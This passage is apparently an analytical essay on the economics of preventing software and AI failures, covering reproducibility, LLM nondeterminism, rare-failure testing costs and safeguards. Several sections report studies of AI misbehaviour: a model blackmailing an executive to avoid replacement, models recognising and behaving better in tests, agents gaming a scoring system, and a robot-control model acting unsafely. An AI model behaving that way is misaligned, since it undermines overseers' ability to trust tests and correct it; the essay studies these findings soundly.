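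Trout and colleagues suggest about $500m of private cover for AI, plus an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. If five developers split $20bn equally, each would owe $4bn, whereas a nuclear operator owes about $158m per reactor. The largest developers could probably afford that, but smaller ones might not be able to. All of them would have to pay just when customers and investors were losing confidence in AI.

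CSIS doubts that the nuclear model transfers easily, because there are about a hundred American reactors in known places, while businesses use AI in millions of different ways. This is a serious problem for insuring every business that uses AI, but much less of one for a scheme that covers only a few developers, such as the one Trout proposes.

A backstop also needs a clear rule for when the government pays. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4bn of losses. An AI disaster could raise harder questions, such as whether one fault in a model caused losses at thousands of businesses or whether the businesses made separate mistakes in using it.

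The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They pointed out in May 2026 that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as one did for cyber risk. Such a market seems likely for common, moderate losses, but it could grow as cyber insurance did and still do little to prevent severe failures. CSIS replies that a public backstop would cost nothing if the optimists are right, because it would never have to pay. This overlooks that a promise of public money can make developers less careful even in years when nobody claims it.

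## What changes when a failure can, or cannot, be reproduced?

A failure is reproducible if engineers can repeat it on demand from recorded conditions. Their organisation can then use it to prevent later failures, whoever pays for the first one. The engineers can watch the failure repeatedly until they find the cause, then run the same conditions after the repair to check that it works. They can also keep those conditions as an automatic test that fails if a later change brings the fault back, which can guard against that fault for years.

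Suppose a fault with a 1-in-10 chance each year of causing a $2m loss has just caused one. If the firm's engineers can reproduce the failure, they might spend $50,000 on the repair and $500 a year on running the test, and avoid an average loss of $200,000 a year. If they can't, they have to guess the cause and wait to see whether the failure returns. They will need nearly 30 years without a failure before they can say with 95% confidence that the yearly chance has fallen below 1 in 10.

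If 200 firms use the same software and face the same fault, one firm's loss could save them a combined $40m a year, but each firm has to install the repair. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, studied failures of more than 2,000 systems made by Tandem Computers, which sold machines designed to keep running when a part broke. He mentions a Tandem finding that a high percentage of outages came from known faults because customers had not installed the available repairs. Customers had some reason to wait, because changing a working system is risky. Maintenance caused about a third of the outages that remained after Gray excluded new products that were still unreliable.

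### Faults that vanish when examined

Gray distinguished two kinds of software fault, named after the physicists Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg. A Bohrbug causes a failure every time the program repeats the operation. A Heisenbug goes away when an engineer looks for it, sometimes because looking changes the program's timing. Gray conjectured that most faults in mature software are Heisenbugs, because testing has already removed the ones that always cause a failure. Those that remain cause failures only under unusual conditions, such as when a device briefly stops working or two processes access the same data at the wrong moment.

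His own evidence came from the error logs of the spooler, the program that manages print jobs, on several dozen Tandem systems. When one spooler process detected a fault, it stopped, and a second process tried the operation again. The second attempt failed in only 1 of 132 cases.

A Heisenbug, a bug that tends to disappear when someone tries to reproduce it, is hard to fix, but a program can recover from it by retrying. If an operation fails once in 1,000 attempts and a retry works 131 times out of 132, automatic retries reduce the failure rate to 1 in 132,000, and nobody has to find the cause. This requires the program to detect the fault and stop before it does any harm, and Knight Capital's router did neither.

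### Yuan and colleagues' 198 failures

A later study found far more failures that engineers could reproduce. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis, which are widely used systems that store or process data on many machines at once. Two investigators separately examined each failure using the report, logs and code, and the team reproduced 73 of them.

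| Property of the failure | Share of the 198 |
|---|---|
| The same sequence of events always causes it | 74% |
| A unit test, which checks one small part of a program, can reproduce it | 77% |
| It needs no more than three events | 90% |
| It needs no more than three machines | 98% |
| The system's logs include every event that triggered it | 84% |

Unit tests can sometimes control timing, so they can reproduce slightly more failures than just those that always recur. Of the 51 failures that did not always recur, 27 depended on when an outside event, such as a user's request, arrived relative to something inside the program. Most of the others came from threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) interfering with each other. Adding a single line of logging could make these thread failures disappear, as Gray had described.

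Yuan and colleagues' 74% and Gray's 1 in 132 are compatible because they measure different things. Gray's second process repeated only the last operation, from a fresh state. A failure that needs three earlier events in a particular order would often not recur then, even though it would recur every time if someone repeated the whole sequence. Retrying can therefore keep a service running through a failure that engineers can later reproduce and repair.

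The 48 catastrophic failures, which affected all or most users, had surprisingly ordinary causes. In 92% of them, the figure that Brooker and Desai cite, the software detected a minor error and then mishandled it. The same was true of only 25% of the other failures. Yuan and colleagues divided the catastrophic failures as follows:

- In 35%, the mistake was trivial. The code for handling the error did nothing except perhaps log it, shut down the whole system for any error at all, or contained a note to finish it later. One such note contributed to an outage on a cluster of 4,000 machines.
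- In another 23%, any test that ran the error-handling code would have revealed the fault.
- In 34%, the developers had not foreseen a complicated situation, and the fault would have been hard to find.
- The remaining 8% did not result from mishandled errors.

Simple tests could have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures, and many of those tests would have needed no knowledge of the particular system. Yuan and colleagues wrote a program called Aspirator that looks for trivial mistakes, and ran it on nine systems. It took less than 15 seconds per system and found 121 bugs and 379 questionable practices, along with 115 false alarms. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour needs half an hour to check each warning, checking all 615 costs about $31,000, or roughly $250 per bug. The checking is worth that cost if it lowers the chance of a $31m loss by at least 0.1 percentage points.

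Aspirator is a cheap safety technique to share because it works on any system in a compatible language. But developers don't always act on the warnings from such a tool. They confirmed or fixed 143 of the 171 problems that the team reported but rejected 17, and one developer replied that he saw no reason to handle every error.

The sample probably overstates the share of failures that engineers can reproduce. It includes only failures that the developers had confirmed and resolved, and developers are less likely to resolve a failure they can't reproduce. If there were another 100 unexplained failures for every 198 in the sample, and none of those 100 always recurred, the 74% would fall to 49%. The sample also leaves out failures that nobody noticed or reported, and many caused by wrong settings, which users tend to discuss in forums instead.

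The 92% also comes from only 48 failures, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 80% to 97%. More importantly for expected cost, Yuan and colleagues counted failures but didn't estimate the loss from each one. If losses are heavy-tailed, a single failure from the remaining 8% could cost more than all the others combined.

### Recording and replaying a program

Logs often contain enough information to reconstruct a failure, but engineers have to search for it. The median failure that Yuan and colleagues reproduced generated 824 log messages. A more complete method is to record a program as it runs, so that engineers can replay the failure exactly.

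*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a free tool that began at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. A processor usually does the same thing given the same starting state and inputs, so rr doesn't need to record every step. It records what the program receives from the operating system, such as the contents of a file, and exactly when each interruption arrives. It also runs only one thread at a time, which stops threads from interfering with each other in ways it can't record. During replay, it supplies the same inputs at the same points.

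Building rr took about five person-years, and engineers have used it on Firefox, Chromium, LibreOffice and other large programs. Recording slows a program each time, by an amount that depends on the program. In four tests, the program took 1.49 to 1.79 times as long to run while being recorded. A job that normally ran many processes in parallel took 7.85 times as long, partly because all its processes had to share one processor core.

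If a firm spends $1m a year on servers and its costs rise in proportion to running time, recording everything at the lower rates would add $0.5m to $0.8m a year. The fault with a 1-in-10 yearly chance of a $2m loss would have the same chance of being recorded each year. If engineers can repair it only with a recording of the failure, capturing one would save about $2m over the next ten years. Recording is therefore worth about $0.2m a year, much less than it costs.

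Recording only 1% of the servers would be cheap, but it would probably miss a failure that happens once on one machine. Recording works much better for a test that fails one time in 50, because engineers can run the test under rr until it fails.

A recorder that costs less to run could change the decision. *iReplayer* (2018) reports slowing programs by only 3% on average while letting them use several threads at once. Recording would then cost the firm $30,000 a year and be well worth it. However, iReplayer guarantees an identical replay only for programs that don't use their own methods to coordinate threads. *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) proposes another compromise for Servo, an experimental browser engine. Its recorder saves only the messages between threads and the order in which the threads run, which takes less space than rr's logs but leaves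 out some sources of variation.

Recording can also hide the failure engineers are looking for. rr runs one thread at a time, which changes a program's timing, so some faults never appear under it. O'Callahan and colleagues added a "chaos mode" that randomly varies the order in which threads run, which helped them reproduce many more bugs.

### Deterministic simulation

Recording helps only after a failure has occurred, whereas deterministic simulation lets engineers search for failures before release. As Brooker and Desai describe it, a simulator runs a whole distributed system in a single thread and controls everything that would normally vary, including the order of messages and the timing of events. It can delay a message or stop a simulated machine at the worst possible moment. If the system fails, engineers can reproduce the failure as often as they like by repeating the run with the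 same settings.

The developers of the database FoundationDB built a simulator before they built the database. They worked entirely in simulation for the first 18 months, according to *Correct and robust, choose both*. FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* estimates that the project has since run the equivalent of about one trillion CPU-hours of simulation. The estimate adjusts for simulated failures being more intense than real ones, so it isn't a count of hours on actual computers. It also doesn't include the number of bugs found or losses avoided.

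Computing time is only part of the recurring cost. Engineers also have less freedom in how they write the system, because every part of it has to behave repeatably. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) explains that the company designed its database to be deterministic from the start, and that the code that coordinates the database avoids running several threads at once. This design lets the company's tests check conditions inside the database that users never see. A firm with an existing product might have to rewrite much of it to get the same benefit.

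Sharing can lower this cost. AWS has released two of its testing tools, Shuttle and Turmoil, for anyone to use. But Brooker and Desai say that even experienced engineers who join AWS are often unfamiliar with deterministic simulation, so a firm that gets the software free still has to pay for training.

A simulator also finds only failures that can arise from the events its developers include. It would have found Knight's fault only if somebody had thought to simulate a server that missed an update, and anyone who thought of that might have checked the servers directly instead.

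### Language models can give different answers to the same request

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and normally chooses one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can make the choices repeatable by saving the seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. They can also set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely token. In theory, the same request will then always produce the same answer.

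In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes giving a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random would differ at least 92% of the time. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

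The differences begin with rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is too small to keep, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

A model's servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the service is. To save time, the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which can slightly change the rounding. That change can reverse the order of two tokens that were almost equally likely. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the answers move further apart. Repeating an answer exactly would therefore require recreating the load from other users, which the person making the request can't see.

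Thinking Machines solved the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, producing 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first repeatable version. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the ordinary software. A provider that spends $100m a year on running its models might pay another $62m, although the researchers had not tried hard to make the method fast.

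The same method could help with training. In one experiment, a model's performance collapsed partway through training because the software that generated its answers and the software that trained it rounded numbers differently. Making their results identical prevented the collapse, but so did a standard statistical correction. The benefit to training may therefore not be enough on its own to justify the slowdown.

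A provider can't avoid the cost of repeatable software by switching to it only after something goes wrong. The original software added numbers in a different order, so the repeatable version might produce a different answer. Saving the text is usually cheaper. Engineers can feed it back to the model up to the point where the model went wrong and see what it was likely to write next. Small rounding differences will remain, but they rarely matter for this purpose.

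### What it costs to see a rare failure

Engineers can replay a bad answer exactly by repeating the model's random choices, whether the model fails in one run in ten or one in a million, so a successful replay doesn't show how often the model fails. To estimate that rate, they have to let the random choices vary and run the model many times.

Repairs are also harder to check when a failure can't be reproduced reliably. When a conventional program passes a test it had always failed, engineers have good evidence that the repair worked. But if a model fails in one run per thousand, almost any change could alter its random choices, and the next run would then succeed 99.9% of the time even if the change had not helped.

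By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens in one run per thousand. The cost rises quickly for rarer failures. The table assumes that each run costs $2, a plausible price for a task that takes an AI agent many steps. Its last column shows the cost of estimating the failure rate to within about 25%, which requires observing around 60 failures.

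| Failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Cost | Cost of estimating the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $600 | $12,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $6,000 | $120,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $600,000 | $12m |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | $6m | $120m |

Measuring a partial improvement can cost more than finding the failure. If a repair halves the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, engineers need about 47,000 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Those runs would cost about $188,000 in total. The engineers still wouldn't know whether retraining had also prevented similar failures in conditions they hadn't tested.

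Whether $6m is too much depends on how often customers use the model and what each failure costs. If customers run an agent 10 million times a year, a one-in-a-million failure will happen about ten times. At $100,000 each, the failures cost $1m a year, so the company would do better to record ordinary use and investigate failures as they occur. If each failure costs $10m, the yearly total is $100m, and it is well worth paying $6m to see one before release. If each new version of the model needs the same tests, the $6m becomes a recurring cost.

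Saved runs can make the search for a rare failure much cheaper. Suppose one run in 20 reaches a dangerous situation, such as an agent finding a password it shouldn't use, and the agent then misuses it one time in 50. The overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If engineers have saved a run at the point where the agent finds the password, 150 restarts from there give a 95% chance of seeing the failure. At $0.40 per restart, that costs $60, instead of $6,000 for full runs. To estimate the overall failure rate, engineers still have to measure how often runs reach dangerous situations. They should also restart from many different ones, because the 1-in-50 chance may vary between them.

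### Reproducing what an AI agent did

An agent's behaviour depends on both its model and the results it gets when it reads a website, changes a file or sends a message. A developer can record these results, as the debugger rr records what a program receives from the operating system. But the recording is useful only while the agent makes the same choices. If the agent opens a file it didn't open the first time, the recording won't contain that file's contents.

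If each step of a rerun has a 5% chance of differing from the recording, a 50-step run will match it only about 8% of the time. To study what else the agent might have done, developers need a simulated environment that can respond to new actions, much as FoundationDB's simulator responds to new sequences of events. Building one is harder for an agent that can use the whole internet than for a database with a limited set of operations.

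*Agentic Misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) measured misbehaviour by AI agents in simulated environments. In one scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's e-mail learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of 100 runs. With a rate that high, 100 runs are enough to put the true figure for that scenario between about 90% and 98%. Anthropic also published the code, so others can run the scenario on new models without redesigning it.

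But a company can't infer from the 96% how often its own agents will blackmail anyone, since the researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced. The model may also have behaved differently when it suspected a test. In a version that asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real, it attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it judged the situation real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was being tested. The researchers did not control which conclusion Claude reached, so the difference doesn't prove that the suspicion itself changed its behaviour.

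When a failure is severe, testers can't avoid this problem by using real systems. For example, they could not safely repeat the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face on the company's own servers.

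## Which parts of this reasoning fail for learned systems?

The argument for paying to prevent software failures rests on six assumptions:

1. Somebody can specify what the system should do.
2. A fault has a location, so engineers can change it and leave everything else alone.
3. A repair lasts and does not cause new faults.
4. Tests resemble real use.
5. The failure rate of one version is a good guide to the next.
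6. The system does not respond to being tested.

Programmed systems don't always meet these assumptions either. Knight Capital broke an old function when it moved some code in 2005, and nobody noticed for seven years. But engineers can usually work out afterwards which assumption failed and fix the problem. This is often much harder with a learned system. Each failed assumption also makes the inputs to the break-even rule less certain.

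### Can anyone specify what the system should do?

Specifications are a weak point even in aviation. Engineers list the hazards an aircraft could face, write safety requirements to deal with them, and check that the finished system meets those requirements. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure in that final check, and that the accidents came from requirements that missed a hazard or handled it badly. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger that a single sensor could fail.

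Bloomfield and Rushby see two further problems with AI. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what customers will use it for, so it can't list all the hazards. And because the model learned its behaviour, engineers can't follow its workings to show that it meets a specification, even if they have one.

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the stronger claim that nobody could specify what a future AI that founds and runs a company should do in every situation that matters. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of work that people do.) In 1994, for example, nobody could have specified how Amazon's founder should run a cloud-computing business, because that kind of business didn't exist. By contrast, Byrnes's former colleagues at an engineering firm, who built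 missile guidance systems and a sensor for a spacecraft that flew through the Sun's outer atmosphere, knew what each device had to do in every situation that mattered. They also had models of how each device worked that predicted the measurements from each test.

Byrnes argues that specifying only what the system must not do would not solve this problem, because a capable system that followed only the letter of the prohibitions would find loopholes. If it reliably followed their spirit, the single prohibition "don't do bad things" would be enough, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a system would do so.

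Some commenters on the essay object that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots, and that current models seem fairly easy to align this way. Another commenter suggests aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks. These points are stronger for today's products than for the systems Byrnes has in mind, since a firm that uses a model to sort invoices, for example, can write down what a correct answer is.

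Even narrow tasks are easy to specify badly, though. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) summarises two audits of popular coding benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified and found serious faults in the tests or problem statements of 59.4%. It had picked problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower. A later audit estimated that roughly 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. Some of the recorded failures were therefore the testers' mistakes.

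Vrdoljak and colleagues, who work for the freelance-engineering company Toptal, tried to avoid this by testing their grading programs. For each of their 100 tasks, the program had to give full marks to an expert's solution and none to the unchanged code. For 35 tasks it also had to accept a different valid solution, and for 30 it had to reject an attempt to cheat. These checks make the results more trustworthy, but they require skilled labour for every task.

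### Does a fault have a location?

Investigators traced Knight's loss to one server and one old function, but a model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, few of which anyone can interpret. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers have to test models from the outside, and that such tests provide "very low confidence".

This is a little too pessimistic, because researchers have found rough locations for some behaviours. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues with a model they trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. They adjusted its internal activity to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. But they knew what to look for because they had put the behaviour there. An engineer investigating an unexpected failure doesn't have that advantage.

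The fault may also lie outside the model. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that accidents often happen when every component works as intended. One example is a model that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used the cost of patients' past treatment to measure how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs, and predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. The developers had worried about bias but did not foresee that their choice of measure would cause it.

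Kroll and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the whole organisation around a system, including its incentives and whether staff can report bad news. Unlike Byrnes, they reject the focus on speculative disasters from future AI, but they and Byrnes would agree that good test scores don't establish that a model is safe to use.

### Can a repair cause new faults?

Developers usually repair a model by training it on examples of the behaviour they want. Training changes numbers that affect many behaviours, so a narrow set of examples can have broad effects.

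In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class. The code was just as flawed, so the broad change depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

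The researchers chose the questions partly because they revealed the effect, so 20% is not the rate for ordinary conversation. Few developers would knowingly train a model on bad behaviour. But the experiment shows that developers can't limit the effects of training just by limiting its subject.

Repairs can also have side effects. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, cite evidence that training a model to answer more consistently can entrench bad tendencies it already has. When they repaired several failures at once in a large model, they rejected any method that made another failure significantly worse. A programmer also reruns old tests after changing a line, but can often tell from the code which parts of the program the change could affect.

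### Can developers fix rare failures one at a time?

Some alignment researchers argue that fixing failures as they appear can never remove most of the risk. They illustrate this with a fire insurer that studies every large fire and prevents that kind from happening again. After a few decades, it has stopped nearly all the fires that used to happen once a year or once a decade. But if losses have a heavy enough tail, most of the expected cost comes from fires so rare that the insurer has never seen one and has done nothing to prevent them.

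Critics answer that an insurer's losses are capped, so the expected cost is finite. The argument's supporters largely accept this. Outside the most extreme disasters, they worry less about one enormous event than about a huge number of different rare cases, each causing a moderate loss.

Suppose a product has ten common faults that each cause ten failures a year, and a million rare faults that each cause one failure every 10,000 years. Each group causes 100 failures a year. Suppose also that developers repair every fault the first time it causes a failure.

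| | Failures per year at the start | After ten years, if each repair fixes one fault | After ten years, if each repair fixes 1,000 similar faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten common faults | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A million rare faults | 100 | 99.9 | 37 |

If each repair fixes only one fault, the developers quickly halve the number of failures and then make almost no further progress, because they repair only about 100 of the million rare faults each year. If each repair also fixes 999 similar faults, they remove 63% of the rare failures in ten years.

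The critics point out that large technology companies release software with many bugs, fix them as users report them, and make a lot of money. The supporters reply that this software is not very reliable and doesn't need to be. If even one in a hundred of its bugs killed somebody, they say, lawsuits would have closed those companies years ago. Each side is right about different products, and MacIver was right to make an exception for aircraft and medical equipment.

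The critics also distinguish mistakes from deliberate harm. They accept that AI systems will make rare mistakes, some of which may kill people, but think a mistake is very unlikely to wipe out humanity by chance. They argue that this would take a system that competently pursued a harmful aim in new situations, and that a system that capable should also be good at applying what people want to rare cases. The supporters answer that a system could understand a rare situation perfectly and still have the wrong aim.

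Neither side can settle that disagreement with evidence from current systems. But experiments can investigate how many other cases a single repair covers, a question that arises from the table.

### Automated repairs of ten common failures

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and its fellows programme provide the best recent evidence that a repair can cover cases it was not designed for. They used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 as automated researchers to work on ten failures, such as deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document.

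For each failure, five agents proposed ways to train a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training on one processor per attempt. They scored every attempt on three to five benchmarks and shared the results. The score was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

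On a benchmark that the agents had never seen, models trained with the highest-scoring method for each of the ten failures did better than the untrained model. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and reduced almost all of the failures in simulated conversations with an automated auditor. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

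These repairs were cheap. Five agents, at about $4 an hour each, cost about $960 for the maximum of 48 hours, plus the cost of the processors. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the price of trying many ideas than of whether agents have better ideas than researchers.

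The repairs were also incomplete. In two of the runs aimed at reducing agreement with users' false beliefs, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. A monitor also caught the agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

A further experiment more closely resembled how companies train their products. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best solution, which used about 2,400 training examples, scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic's training also had to address many problems the audit didn't measure.

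Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive later training on other tasks. All ten failures they studied were also common enough to have benchmarks, and they acknowledge that an automated researcher cannot work on a failure so new or rare that nobody has built a test for it. The study is good evidence that repairs can generalise among common failures, which makes the last column of the table more plausible, but it does not measure how much the repairs reduce rare failures.

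### Do tests resemble use?

A model that does well in tests can fail when the conditions change. Byrnes compares this to a car that drives safely 99.99% of the time on a warm, dry indoor track. That record is very weak evidence of how the car will handle at high speed in cold rain, and more laps of the same track won't help. If engineers can't test the car in the rain, they need to understand it well enough to predict how rain will affect it.

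In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of much smaller changes. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. (τ-bench originally had 50 of these tasks, but an earlier check had found errors in 24.) They made the agents' tools fail with 20% probability, changed data formats, and reworded each task in five ways without altering its meaning.

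Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well. They varied much more in how well they handled rewording, although the newest models were modestly better. By the standards of ordinary engineering, it is odd that a change a person would barely notice did more damage than a technical fault. A developer could easily leave such changes out of a test because they seem trivial.

### Does a more capable model fail less often?

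A firm can reuse a failure rate from an old version of a program if it knows that the relevant code hasn't changed. But retraining a model can change any of its behaviour, so a developer that releases six versions a year would have to repeat the $6m search for a one-in-a-million failure for each one, at a cost of $36m a year.

Spending on shared safety techniques could be lower if failure rates fell predictably as models improved. Rabanser and colleagues looked for such a trend over 24 months of model releases. They ran each task five times and measured reliability separately from average success. Overall reliability improved moderately on customer-service tasks but hardly at all on the GAIA benchmark, even though the models had become much more accurate.

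The details were mixed. Newer models were better at judging how likely they were to have succeeded, and they broke rules less often, for example by changing a booking without permission. But they did not become much more consistent from one run to the next. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency on each task by

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A model that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in four scores 0.36.

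A model that fails all five runs also scores 1. If its successor succeeds in four of the five, consistency falls from 1 to 0.36, although almost every customer would prefer the successor. Consistency can therefore stagnate partly because models have begun to solve tasks they used to fail every time. The measure is still useful to a firm deciding whether it can leave an agent unsupervised, because a failure that happens every time is easy to find in advance.

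ExpertCrowd-SWE shows how far the best run can be from the dependable result. Vrdoljak and colleagues gave seven models five attempts at each of their 100 coding tasks.

| Model | Average score | Tasks fully solved at least once | Tasks fully solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 36 | 15 |

A firm that can check results well could let Opus try each task five times and keep the best attempt. A firm that has to rely on every attempt would do better with Astra on these tasks, even though Astra's average score is slightly lower. The gap between the last two columns is probably smaller in ordinary work, because Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that current models found difficult.

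Reliability does not always lag behind capability. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined agents on CORE-Bench, which asks them to reproduce the results of published research. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent. The agents were unexpectedly underconfident, succeeding in 93% of runs but reporting an average confidence of only 32.1%. Reliability may catch up once a task becomes easy, in which case firms' systems would be least dependable where they have only just begun to use AI.

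Expected cost can rise even as the failure rate falls. If a new agent fails half as often per task but a firm gives it ten times as many tasks, the firm will have five times as many failures.

### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

Unlike a bridge, a language model might behave better when it is being inspected. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model which kind each transcript was.

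Li and colleagues report the result as the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies scored highest in its family. Some of the variation came from the writing style of the models in the transcripts, because all the models doing the rating tended to take Claude's sessions for real use. They also note that their public transcripts may not match what any one company's customers send.

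Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from noticing one unprompted and acting on it. The evidence on whether models act on it is mixed:

- According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic suppressed signs of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.
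- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that similar experiments on other models have had effects of different sizes and even in different directions.
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.
- *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. It found no systematic effect on outcomes, and the episodes that looked like tests may have differed in other ways. In one of them, a model reasoned that the right answer might be to refuse, and then poured the liquid anyway.

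For a common failure, the resulting error may be small. If recognition caused the whole difference in *SayDo*, and a model recognised a fifth of the tests, the measured failure rate would be 36% instead of 39%.

If a model recognises tests and behaves well in them, a developer can greatly underestimate the rate of a rare failure. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If the model recognised 90% of the tests and always behaved well in those, only 300 were informative, and the upper bound rises to 1 in 100. If it recognised all of them, the tests give no upper bound. Nobody has shown that a current model behaves this strategically across a whole set of tests, but passing every test doesn't rule it out.

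Developers can't rely on models to say when they recognise a test. Li and colleagues point out that models which answer without written reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator has already declined to judge one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

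Repairs can make this problem worse. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that opposes building superhuman AI for now, published the article in December 2025, but the views are the author's own.) A driver notices a flat tyre at once, but may not notice a flat spare until it is needed. If developers train a model until it stops misbehaving in a test, it may have lost the tendency to misbehave, or it may have learned to recognise the test, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one.

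In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that increased signs of test recognition. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only for signs that a monitor can detect.

### Safeguards around the model

A firm doesn't have to make a model reliable if it can stop the model's failures from doing much harm. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, which are simple systems that check what a complicated one does. For example, a nuclear plant's protection system needs only a few measurements, such as temperature and pressure, to determine when to shut down the reactor.

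Suppose an AI agent pays a firm's suppliers, and ordinary code blocks any payment that would take the day's total above $50,000. The agent can then lose at most $50,000 a day through bad payments, whatever causes its mistakes. The firm needn't know how often the agent fails or whether it can tell when it is being tested. It only has to make sure that the limit works, unlike Knight Capital's, and that the agent can't change it, and engineers know how to do both.

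Guards work best when checking an action is much easier than choosing it. A program can compare a payment with a limit, but it can't check medical advice or decide whether a request about chemistry comes from a student or a poisoner. Companies often use a second learned system for those decisions, which brings back the problems of testing and shared failure modes. Bloomfield and Rushby think that adding a second, different system probably makes a failure much less likely, but that nobody can say by how much.

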